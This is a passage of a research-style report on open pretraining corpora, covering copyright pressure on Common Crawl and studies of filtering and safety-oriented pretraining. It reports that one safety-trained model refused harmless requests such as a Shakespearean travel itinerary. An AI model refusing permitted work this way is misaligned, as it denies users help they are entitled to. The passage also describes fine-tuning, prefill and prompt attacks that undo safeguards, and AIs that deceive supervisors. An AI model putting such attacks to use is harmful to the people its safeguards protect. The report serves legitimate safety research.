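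The makers of open corpora have also faced a few lawsuits. In October 2023 a group of authors, including former Arkansas governor Mike Huckabee, sued EleutherAI, Meta, Microsoft and Bloomberg over Books3, but they soon dropped EleutherAI from the case. In Germany a photographer sued LAION, a nonprofit that publishes datasets for training image models. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024 under the copyright exception for scientific research, and an appeal court upheld the result in December 2025. The result offers European researchers some encouragement, but the court was judging only the copying LAION did while preparing its dataset. That dataset contains links to pictures, whereas FineWeb contains the pages themselves.

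Two recent American suits target companies with more money than the organisations that give corpora away. PayAuthors' *Independent publisher Reservoir sues Anthropic over lyrics to 853 songs* (2026) describes an October complaint alleging that Anthropic trained Claude on Common Crawl, Books3 and the Pile. In November the New York Times and several regional newspapers accused Brave, a software company, of selling scraped news to AI developers, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*. A ruling could still affect the organisations that give corpora away, because if a court holds that a company infringed copyright by downloading the Pile, it will be hard to argue that posting the Pile was legal.

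The threat of lawsuits seems to have harmed the supply of open data more than the lawsuits themselves. EleutherAI observes that the leading companies disclosed much more about their pretraining data before 2023. Researchers at some companies told EleutherAI that they couldn't release their work on data because of lawsuits. This account is second-hand and EleutherAI names no one, but company lawyers very likely advised against release.

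### Common Crawl and the publishers

The largest risk to future corpora lies in their main source, Common Crawl. DCLM, FineWeb and Nemotron-CC take nearly all their original text from it, and Dolma and Dolma 3 take most of theirs. Even the Common Pile includes openly licensed pages from Common Crawl.

Common Crawl is still running normally. Its *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts (roughly, websites), collected between 6 and 19 November. The crawl on the same dates a year earlier had 2.29 billion pages from 45.2 million hosts, according to its *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025). Pages fell by 4% and hosts by 9%, while the number of addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before rose by about a fifth. Two crawls are too few to establish a trend, and the drop in hosts could come from blocking or from a change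 in what Common Crawl chose to visit.

News publishers have been leaving in large groups, though the totals give little indication of which sites have gone. Since September 2025, Common Crawl has published a registry of everyone who has sent it a legal request to opt out, because many people who use the data did not know about the requests (Common Crawl, 2025). *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) lists the BBC, the Guardian, the Financial Times, the Washington Post, Reuters and Le Monde among those in the registry. A single entry from the News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, covers more than 900 news websites.

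In late April 2026 the same trade body sent Common Crawl a letter listing its demands. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that the letter listed 20 publishers that had opted out, including CNN, NBC and USA Today. In June the lawyer for another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter, which Tobitt saw. Digital Content Next demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' copyrighted and paywalled text and delete what it already had. It also rejected a registry, arguing that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime".

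Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, explains in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) that nobody can edit the archive files after publication without breaking them. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the publisher's pages out of later crawls and hides the old ones from its public search tools, but it does not change the old files. PPC Land (2026) reports that the archive files had not changed since 2016, and The Atlantic found New York Times articles still in the archive after Common Crawl had agreed to remove them. Skrenta denies having misled anyone and says that Common Crawl never called the removal process instantaneous or complete.

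Researchers can, for now, still get older newspaper text from Common Crawl's archive, which angers the publishers. That could change abruptly if a court ordered Common Crawl to actually delete the text, because it would have to rebuild or withdraw whole files. Hugging Face hosts a mirror of the monthly archive, which would help if Common Crawl ran out of money or lost its servers. The mirror would help less against a copyright claim, since a publisher can send the same letter to Hugging Face.

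Another of the News/Media Alliance's demands could harm alignment research more than content removals. In *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, the trade body asks Common Crawl to prohibit the use of its repository "for AI purposes". The list of demands makes no exception for universities, and pretraining a model to study its values is plainly an AI purpose. In the same statement, however, the trade body's president, Danielle Coffey, asks only that Common Crawl tell users its content is not authorised for commercial use, which would not restrict academic work. Common Crawl has not agreed to either version. In *Q2 2026 Update*, Skrenta (2026) describes work on technical standards that would let websites express their preferences.

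Funding is a lesser worry. The family trust of Common Crawl's founder, Gil Elbaz, has paid for nearly all of the organisation's work for more than fifteen years, and Skrenta says donations from AI companies cover only a small part of its needs. Tobitt reports that the donors include OpenAI and Anthropic. A long lawsuit could still be very expensive for an organisation with a small staff and one main backer, even if it won.

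### Ageing snapshots

A corpus that nobody updates lacks recent writing about AI, which matters for alignment research. The DCLM pool stops at the end of 2022, about a month after ChatGPT appeared, so it is missing almost everything people have written since about living with AI assistants or about their failures. A base model trained on DCLM learns how an AI behaves mainly from older writing, much of it fiction and speculation. Adding web pages from 2026 might raise or lower the misalignment rate that Tice and colleagues measured in their baseline, but nobody can tell without training on some.

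Chatbots wrote very little of the text in older crawls, so researchers who want to know how human writing shapes a model may prefer a crawl from 2019. Understanding current models requires fresh crawls, but news publishers are withdrawing from those.

Hugging Face has partly kept FineWeb up to date by adding crawls from 2025. Anyone else can process the November 2026 crawl themselves, because the processing code for FineWeb and Dolma 3 is public, but this takes a lot of storage and some time.

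### The few organisations that make corpora

Most groups would rather download a finished corpus than build one, but few organisations make them. In 2025 EleutherAI named only Ai2, Hugging Face, Zyphra and LLM360 as examples of developers that still released their training data, and noted that the number of public corpora was growing far more slowly than the number of public models. Nvidia, Stanford's Marin project and the Swiss AI Initiative, which develops the Apertus models, now release training data too.

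Storage is even more concentrated. Hugging Face hosts all seven corpora that are still officially available, or at least copies of them. It has been generous to Ai2, roughly tripling its storage to nearly two petabytes in August 2026 and lifting the usual limits on download speed (Ai2, 2026). But American law protects a host from liability for its users' uploads if, among other conditions, it removes material promptly after a valid complaint. A host therefore has good reason to remove a corpus first and dispute the complaint later, if at all.

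Nvidia gives away data because doing so helps it sell chips. Nathan Lambert, in the newsletter *Interconnects*, argues that open models benefit the company by keeping it from depending on a few giant customers, who might design their own chips. In November 2026, Lambert described the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as a major setback for open models in the United States. Nvidia still has a business reason to support whatever sells chips, but that might not always include publishing a pretraining corpus.

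Ai2 matters more to academics than its size suggests because its models are fully open. In March 2026 its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, left. The chair of the board, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work at the largest scale and that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to consider whether trying to keep up with the technology giants was a good use of charitable money.

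By May, at least ten people from Ai2 had joined Microsoft, including what GeekWire called the core of the Olmo team. Six of them, Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski, co-wrote the Olmo 3 paper. Soldaini had also led work on the original Dolma, so Ai2 lost expertise in making corpora as well as training models.

The institute's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on the instructions of Ai2's late founder, Paul Allen. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that Ai2 used to receive an overall annual budget but now has to submit proposals, and that this contributed to the departures. A corpus may do badly under this system because it is expensive, takes years to prove its worth, and leads mostly to discoveries made by others.

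Lambert, who had worked on post-training for Olmo, left as well. In *Farewell Ai2*, published on Interconnects, Lambert writes that changes were clearly coming once Olmo 3 was out, and refers to a "rebuild" at the institute. Lambert writes warmly about Ai2 and says it still has plenty of resources for research. Lambert also mentions visiting a leading university where many graduate students said they were building on Olmo.

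All this raised the question of whether Ai2 would keep pretraining models from scratch, which gives it a reason to build corpora. Ai2 has said repeatedly that it will. Its spokesperson told GeekWire that only a small number of people had left and that the mission was unchanged. Hilf had said in March that every programme planned for 2026 was fully funded. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) announced that a new computing cluster was running, part of a $152 million project funded by the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia. In it, Iz Beltagy, an original Olmo team member who had returned to lead Olmo research, listed "scaled pretraining" among the plans. In July, Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) restated the commitment to releasing training data, and in October Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, new software for training large models.

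Ai2 has since backed its statements of commitment with a release. On 30 November 2026, it published Olmicro, five base models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, all pretrained from scratch. *Introducing Olmicro* presents them as a replacement for Pythia, a family of small models from 2023 that researchers have used heavily to study how models learn. Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, and can process only 2,048 tokens at a time, compared with about 64,000 for Olmicro models.

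Olmicro comes with its training data, its code and 1,707 checkpoints. The checkpoints could help settle the disagreement over when to add alignment text. A researcher could start from several points in the same training run, add the same documents at each and compare the results, without repeating the earlier part of the run. A trend fitted to the four smaller models predicted the largest one's average test score to within 0.3 points, so results at one size give at least some indication of results at the next, though nobody has checked whether this holds for values as well as skills. Most of Olmicro's layers differ in design from those in most language models, which may affect how far the findings carry over.

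The release only partly answers the doubts about Ai2. The largest Olmicro model was pretrained on 5.07 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, so the institute can evidently still handle a full-size corpus. But that model has less than a tenth of Olmo 3's parameters, and well under half as many as the models Tice and colleagues trained. Jon Peddie Research reported that the five-year, $152 million project would produce its first major model after about 18 months, which means early 2027, counting from the award in August 2025.

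## What has filtering open corpora shown?

Removing documents on a technical subject from an open corpus can leave a model with little knowledge of that subject, with little effect on its other skills. Some of this gap remains even after later training on the subject. The benefits of removing toxic text are less clear, because including some of it in training can make a model's toxic output easier to reduce afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from three studies, all of which used text that anyone can download.

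### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its corpus

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford wanted to know whether an open-weight model would be safer if it had never learned certain information than if it had been trained not to reveal it. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can screen the questions and answers. But anyone who has a model's parameters can fine-tune it, meaning train it further on text of their choice, until it stops refusing.

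O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of about 1,270 multiple-choice biology questions, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Experts wrote the questions to be harmless in themselves but close to subjects relevant to weapons. The set comes with 24,453 papers on those subjects and 66,360 on general biology, which gave the researchers labelled examples of what to remove and what to keep.

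The first stage of the filter was a list of keywords. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, picked out specialised terms from about 15,000 of the sensitive papers, then checked each term again individually. Removing terms that were too common in general biology left 6,178. Ordinary text search, which needs no expensive chips, then went through some 410 million pretraining documents and flagged any that contained two or more of the terms.

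On a labelled test set, the list caught 98% of the documents it should have, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. A second stage therefore used ModernBERT, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, to estimate the probability that each flagged document belonged to the target subject. The filter kept a flagged document only if that probability was below about 1%, a very cautious threshold. At a 50% threshold, the two stages together would have removed under 1% of the pretraining documents.

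Two versions of the filter matter most for the results. The "strong" filter removed every document the keyword list flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared, so it removed only 5.0% of the midtraining documents. The weak filter still discarded a lot of harmless text, including a report on oil prices that mentioned Covid, an article about a basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting C# code.

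### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues then trained their models from scratch, including the unfiltered one that Tice and colleagues later reused. Each has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. All the pretraining text and half the midtraining text came from DCLM. The rest was scientific papers, Wikipedia, question-and-answer pages and worked instructions. Filtering left slightly too little text, so the filtered models were trained on some of it twice to reach the same total. Otherwise the training was identical.

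Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing should score 25%, so the test can overstate what a model knows. The researchers therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the four options together. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as its choice.

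| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target subject, options shown | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Target subject, options scored separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were scored separately. They did better when they could see the options, perhaps because some questions still contained clues to the answer. The weak filter caused no measurable loss in general ability. I would not call its higher average score a benefit, because most of the gain comes from a single test, LAMBADA, and the unfiltered model's score on that test differs by almost five points between two of the paper's tables.

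The unfiltered model was not very knowledgeable. It answered 43% of the questions correctly, compared with 65% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger. The filter therefore had less knowledge to keep out than it would have in a commercial model.

### Fine-tuning and open books

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models would stay ignorant of the target subject by fine-tuning them on the sensitive papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a chosen subject comes up. The protection from circuit breaking soon disappeared, even when the fine-tuning text was only Wikipedia articles. The filtered models learned nothing about the target subject from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning on the sensitive papers did raise their scores, but never to the level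 of the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards.

The attack was small, using 300 million tokens, or about 0.05% of the number each model had trained on. The researchers acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run many thousands. They expect good text to be harder to get than compute, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They leave open how much effort a real attacker would need.

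The main limit of filtering is that a model can use knowledge it has never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of the sensitive papers. The filtered model scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given the right one. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with relevant text in the prompt. This weakness matters more now than it did in 2025, because people increasingly use models as agents that search for the information they need. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences available but advises developers not to rely on it alone.

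Attempts to strengthen filtering with other methods have had mixed results. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology to the midtraining data, but this brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the target subject. *DETER* (2026) describes a more successful method, which suppresses learning about the target subject during pretraining on the filtered corpus. The resulting models were substantially harder to fine-tune on that subject than models trained with filtering alone, and lost little performance elsewhere.

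### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document filter keeps or discards a whole page, even if little of it is about the target subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual tokens instead. Rathi is at Anthropic and Stanford, and Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's GPT-2 paper, is an independent researcher. They used FineWeb-Edu and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They chose this test because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability.

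They found that about 77% of documents in the corpus contained some medical tokens. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Dropping those documents would therefore remove a lot of harmless text and still leave medical sentences in many of the others.

They tested two ways of filtering tokens. Loss masking leaves the text intact but gives the model no credit for predicting the flagged tokens. In terms of the usual training objective, it minimises

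$$-\sum_j m_j \log p(x_j \mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1}),$$

where $m_j$ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the medical words as context for what follows. Removal also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the word, at the price of sentences with holes in them.

Because labelling tokens by hand was impractical, Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can often interpret, and picked out 600 features related to medicine. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This gave them enough examples to train a classifier that needed much less compute, which they used to label the whole corpus.

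In experiments on models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, filtering worked better as the models grew. At the largest size, removing tokens left a model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The 7,000 looks like an extrapolation, because computing power grows roughly with the square of model size under the training recipe used, so the largest model used only about 900 times as much as the smallest. Even so, the gap between 7,000 and 30 is wide enough that token removal probably does work better than document filtering.

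On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. They did slightly worse at biology and no worse at unrelated subjects. Their free-form answers could be fluent but nonsensical. For example, when asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with token removal answered that a cold involves a lack of heat.

Fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge, and larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, a method for making a finished model unlearn a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues reported a much stronger result for document filtering. The two studies measured resistance differently, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately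 removed too much text, whereas Rathi and Radford set their classifier to balance missed text against false alarms.

The effect was about ten times weaker when filtering started 40% of the way through training rather than at the start. Starting from another group's partly trained model is therefore unlikely to work for filtering, though it may be enough for adding text.

Nobody knows whether the trend continues in much larger models. Rathi and Radford suggest that it could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines the same question for models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. Some subjects may also be harder to separate than medicine and biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*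 (2026) gives the example of computer security, where the skills for attack and defence overlap.

### When toxic text helps

Developers were filtering out toxic text long before anyone tried to filter out biology. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that base models trained on more strictly filtered versions of C4, a cleaned web corpus, tended to write less toxic text. However, few people use a base model directly. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after further treatment.

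Their reasoning starts from the fact that a model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions. If each concept $i$ corresponds to a direction $v_i$ of length one, they define its entanglement as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

which is high when the direction nearly coincides with that of some other concept. Suppressing a highly entangled concept damages its neighbour too. In a toy model with four dimensions and twelve features, a feature became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. Li and colleagues suspected that a model trained on very clean text has a poorly separated concept of toxicity, which makes toxicity hard to remove.

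To test this, they trained models with Olmo-1B's design on C4 plus varying amounts of text from a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, that is notorious for racist and obscene messages. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20 to 26 billion tokens. They trained two models at each level to reduce the influence of chance.

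They then applied several treatments and had the models continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups. An automatic scorer rated the results from 0 to 100, where higher is more toxic:

| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
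| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

(Steering means finding the direction in a model's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text, and pushing the activity the other way while the model writes.)

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic but made every treated model less toxic. The reduction ranged from under two points with ordinary fine-tuning to twenty with weak steering. The 2.6 in the last row is partly due to damage to the model, since strong steering made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text. Weak steering gives a fairer comparison. It left the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering left the C4 model, and did much less harm to its general ability.

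Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts meant to force harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the C4 model. The test used only 200 prompts, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

Li and colleagues' results don't show that developers should stop filtering. Steering worked best with about 10% 4chan text, and adding more began to undo the benefit. Real corpora contain less toxic text than that. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* cites an estimate that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training corpus were toxic, compared with 0.6% in C4. The smallest amount Li and colleagues added, 5%, lowered the score after training on better and worse answers from 38.9 to 33.9. Leaving a normal amount of toxic text in a corpus may therefore help only a little.

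*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite posts from the same 4chan board, to remove the abuse while keeping any useful facts. If Li and colleagues are right about the mechanism, this would lose the benefit they found, because a model trained on the rewritten posts would no longer see what abuse looks like.

### Knowledge and behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues propose reconciling the findings by distinguishing knowledge from tendencies. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a few documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests are tendencies, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. The researchers suspect that a model has to understand such a tendency to avoid it.

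They tested the idea on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*. Without an attack, the model trained on safety-filtered data complied with none of the harmful requests, while the unfiltered model scored 0.16 on a 0-to-1 scale. When the prompt contained examples of an assistant complying, the filtered model scored 0.85 and the unfiltered one 0.67. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, the two scored about the same. These results fit their explanation, but the models were small, and the filtered model's corpus also included rewritten text and refusals, judging by the model's file name.

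Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. This seems at first to contradict Li and colleagues. The model trained with document filtering, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a model can easily tell words it has trained on from words it hasn't. Consistent with this, models trained without medical tokens were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another. Insults, by contrast, are usually made of familiar words, so a model needs experience of how people use those words to recognise an insult.

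This distinction matters for pretraining-stage alignment because honesty and restraint are tendencies, and filtering has worked most clearly on knowledge. Tice and colleagues likewise got better results from adding examples of well-behaved AIs than from only filtering out discussion of misaligned ones. A direct test would remove toxic text from one copy of a corpus and a technical subject from another, then train models of the same size on each. The open corpora already contain enough text for this test.

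### What the researchers lacked

Computing power was the largest expense in *Deep Ignorance*. A $476,000 contract covered the pretraining runs, which took roughly 15,600 H100 hours per model. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the chips for developing the filters, and the fine-tuning attacks ran on Isambard, a British research cluster. Running the filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for a model.

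The other two studies were cheaper. Rathi had support from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and from Anthropic's fellowship programme. The largest models in that study were trained on eight H200 chips. Harvard's Kempner Institute gave Kenneth Li a fellowship and provided the computing for the 4chan experiments. Each of those runs took less than 12 hours on 16 H100s, which would cost under $400 at the price Ettinger and colleagues use.

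None of the three groups reports that a licence, a crawler block or a copyright claim kept it from text it needed. Rathi and Radford say they lacked the resources to train models large enough to study dangerous abilities directly. Their one problem with data was that ordinary FineWeb contained too little medical text for even their largest models to do well on medical tests. They solved it by switching to FineWeb-Edu, and they used the Common Pile's collection of PubMed papers as a source of text for their classifier and fine-tuning attacks.

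O'Brien and colleagues had to work around missing information, because the WMDP team had not shared its own keyword list or said which paper each question came from. The labelled examples were also nearly all scientific papers, so the researchers had a model rewrite them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the subject in other kinds of text. They also withheld their own filtered data as a precaution against misuse, so a copyright licence would not make it available to other researchers.

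They say nobody had studied filtering properly before because cost and effort had kept academics and nonprofits out of pretraining research. Companies could afford the work but, they say, had little reason to publish it, partly because of the risk of copyright suits.

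## What has training on preferences and curated safety text shown?

Marking bad text or adding good text has usually changed a model's behaviour more than filtering has, at least in models small enough for outside researchers to train. Much of the benefit depends on post-training, and a few contrary examples in post-training can undo it. These experiments have used very little restricted text, because automatic scorers produced the labels and language models wrote nearly all the added documents.

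### Learning from bad text without imitating it

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues proposed training a model to learn from all of its text but imitate only the better part. They wanted an alternative to filtering, which throws away useful text along with the bad, and to fine-tuning afterwards, which has to undo habits the model has already formed.

The experiments covered three tasks: avoiding toxic language, not leaking personal details such as email addresses, and writing code that follows PEP 8, Python's official style guide. Each model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, taken from the Pile for the first two tasks and from public code on GitHub for the third.

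"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" used automated scores rather than human ratings of the training text. Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments, estimated how likely each sentence was to be toxic. Other software counted personal details and breaches of the style guide. This made it practical to score billions of tokens. However, Korbak and colleagues used the same scorers to grade the finished models, so a model that had learned to write toxic text that Detoxify misses would have looked less toxic than it was.

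Conditional training, which marks each segment of text as "good" or "bad", did best overall. If a document consists of segments $x^1,\dots,x^n$ (sentences or lines of code), segment $x^i$ gets the marker $c^i$, which is "good" if its reward $R(x^i)$ from the scorer reaches a threshold $t$. Training minimises

$$-\log p(c^1,x^1,c^2,x^2,\dots,c^n,x^n),$$

which is the usual objective applied to the document with its markers included.

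After scoring, an invented post about a ferry might read: "(*good*) The ferry was an hour late again. (*bad*) The captain is a useless idiot. (*good*) We got home after dark." The model still learns from the second sentence how people write insults, but anyone who wants polite text prompts the model with the "good" marker. The filter in the same study averaged the scores over a whole document, so it could have removed all three sentences because of the one insult.

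Korbak and colleagues also tried three other objectives. The first lowered the probability of every token in a bad segment, and the other two, taken from reinforcement learning, gave more weight to segments with higher rewards. The first worked well against toxicity but much less well on the other tasks, while the other two had little effect.

Conditional training cut the average toxicity score roughly thirteenfold, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. General ability was measured by the probability each model assigned to text written by GPT-3, and conditional training gave the best trade-off between the two measures. Filtering came first or second at reducing unwanted text, and first on code style, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method did. On code, the model trained with conditional training wrote fewer working programs than one trained in the ordinary way.

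They then took ordinary models that were halfway or nine-tenths of the way through training and switched them to the new objectives for the rest. Switching late was always worse than using the new objectives from the start. On personal details, conditional training from the start scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for a model that switched halfway. Another language model, writing prompts to draw out personal details, needed ten rounds to make the fully conditional model leak as much as a fine-tuned one did after the first round. The attacks were still getting more effective at the tenth round, though.

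These models were very small even for 2023, and avoiding insults is a limited test of values. But Korbak and colleagues note that Google also used the method in PaLM 2 and got good results on toxicity with markers on only a fraction of the pretraining text.

### Rewriting harmful pages

*Safety Pretraining*, a 2025 project led from Carnegie Mellon University, combined markers with a lot of new text. Pratyush Maini's team trained SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, mainly on FineWeb-Edu, with some code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. Two automatic scorers rated each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and the team used the higher score.

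The team had to test different models to find a good scorer. One, a version of Llama 3.1, gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". The team settled on a model from Alibaba's Qwen family together with a small classifier trained on examples labelled by GPT-4. They deliberately made the pair strict, so it also flagged some harmless pages.

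The team added the kinds of text one at a time to see what each contributed. After post-training, all the models refused most harmful requests, so the team fine-tuned each one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This fine-tuning tends to weaken a model's safety training. The team then counted how often each model complied with harmful requests.

A model trained on ordinary web text complied 38.8% of the time. A model trained only on pages with a score of 0 did worse, complying 43.8% of the time. The team's explanation is that a model trained without harmful text hasn't learned how to respond to it, much as Kenneth Li's 4chan experiments suggested.

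The team had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3, adding context. In one example, the caption of a postcard showing a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. About 100 billion tokens of these rewrites reduced compliance to 33.6%. The worst pages became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and adding those reduced compliance to 25.1%. Turning the dialogues into articles about the ethics involved, which the team called moral education, reduced it to 20.0%.

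Finally, the team added a marker to harmful passages, inserting it at random places until it made up about 5% of the passage. The team also changed how the model generates text. At each step, the software takes several possible continuations, calculates how likely the marker is to follow each one, and drops the half with the highest probabilities. With the markers, compliance fell to about 8%. Adding them only in post-training left compliance at about 30%, so the early exposure seems to have mattered.

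The model trained on rewritten pages, refusals and moral education averaged 42.9% across nine standard tests of general ability, compared with 42.8% for the model trained on ordinary text. It scored lower on mathematics (4.7% compared with 7.0%), though neither model could do much mathematics.

The bigger drawback may be needless refusals. Maini's team found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. But Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University (a different group from the one that used 4chan text) later tested the released model, SafeLM, and found that it declined to write an itinerary for a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare, calling it culturally inappropriate, and wouldn't help with an advertisement for nappies. It scored 13% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, while their own ordinary model scored 27%. The two models had different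 post-training, so the pretraining text may not fully explain the gap. Still, a model trained on a very large number of polite refusals could well score better on safety partly by refusing more requests of every kind.

### Teaching a model to check its own text

Li and colleagues also argue that making the training text safe isn't enough, because a model can infer harmful information from harmless information. To test this cleanly, they invented a small medical world with fictional drugs and symptoms, and trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of text about it. They counted a statement that a drug causes heart failure as safe, since a patient might need to know about side effects, but counted telling someone which drug would cause heart failure as harmful.

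They then removed every sentence of the harmful kind. The model had still learned the facts in the other direction, and it could reverse them. When an attacker wrote the first word of the answer, the model gave the harmful answer 31% of the time. Rewriting the harmful sentences as warnings did no better, with a rate of 43%. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome nearly eliminated the harmful answers, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%.

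Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, leaves the documents as they are and inserts a short verdict from a small classifier, Qwen3Guard, after every stretch of up to 100 words. The verdict on a safe passage is just the word "Safe". If a passage is unsafe, the verdict gives the type of harm and a marker ends the document, so the model learns to stop there. In the invented world, this reduced harmful answers to 8% with no loss of accuracy.

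Each verdict follows the text it judges, whereas SafeLM's markers could appear before the harmful sentence they referred to. The model therefore gets constant practice at assessing what it has just written. It also needs no special software to answer questions.

In a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They then attacked the models by supplying the first 20 characters of a harmful answer. An ordinary model continued the harmful answer 64% of the time, while the model with verdicts in both pretraining and post-training did so 7% of the time.

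Post-training accounted for most of the reduction, however. Adding verdicts only in post-training lowered the rate to 18%, so pretraining accounted for only about the last ten points. Adding them only in pretraining had no effect, leaving the rate at 65%. The model had practised the habit on web pages, but ordinary post-training did not reinforce it in conversation.

The method reduced general ability only slightly, from an average of 47.6% to 46.8% across six tests. The model also helped with slightly more of the harmless requests than the ordinary one did. But the method offers little protection once somebody else has the parameters. When the developer controlled the fine-tuning, and could mix in some reminders and make the model begin each answer with a verdict, training on harmful examples raised compliance to only 7%. Without those two precautions, compliance reached 79.5%. Filtering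 resists that sort of attack much better, at least for the specialised biology that O'Brien and colleagues removed.

### Documents about well-behaved AIs

Tice and colleagues wanted to influence what an AI does when it has a choice, such as whether to deceive its supervisors, whereas verdicts and refusals mostly concern what users ask for. They reasoned that the web contains a lot of writing about AIs that go wrong, from science fiction to research papers on AI risk, and that a model might draw on it when playing the part of an AI. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

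The two models described earlier, one trained on ordinary text and one with added documents about AIs acting well, belong to a set of four. The third was trained with added documents in which an AI chooses badly, which made up about 1% of its data. For the fourth, the researchers removed most writing about AI from the corpus and repeated some of the remaining text to make up for the lost length. All four started from 500 billion tokens of DCLM and went through the same kind of midtraining.

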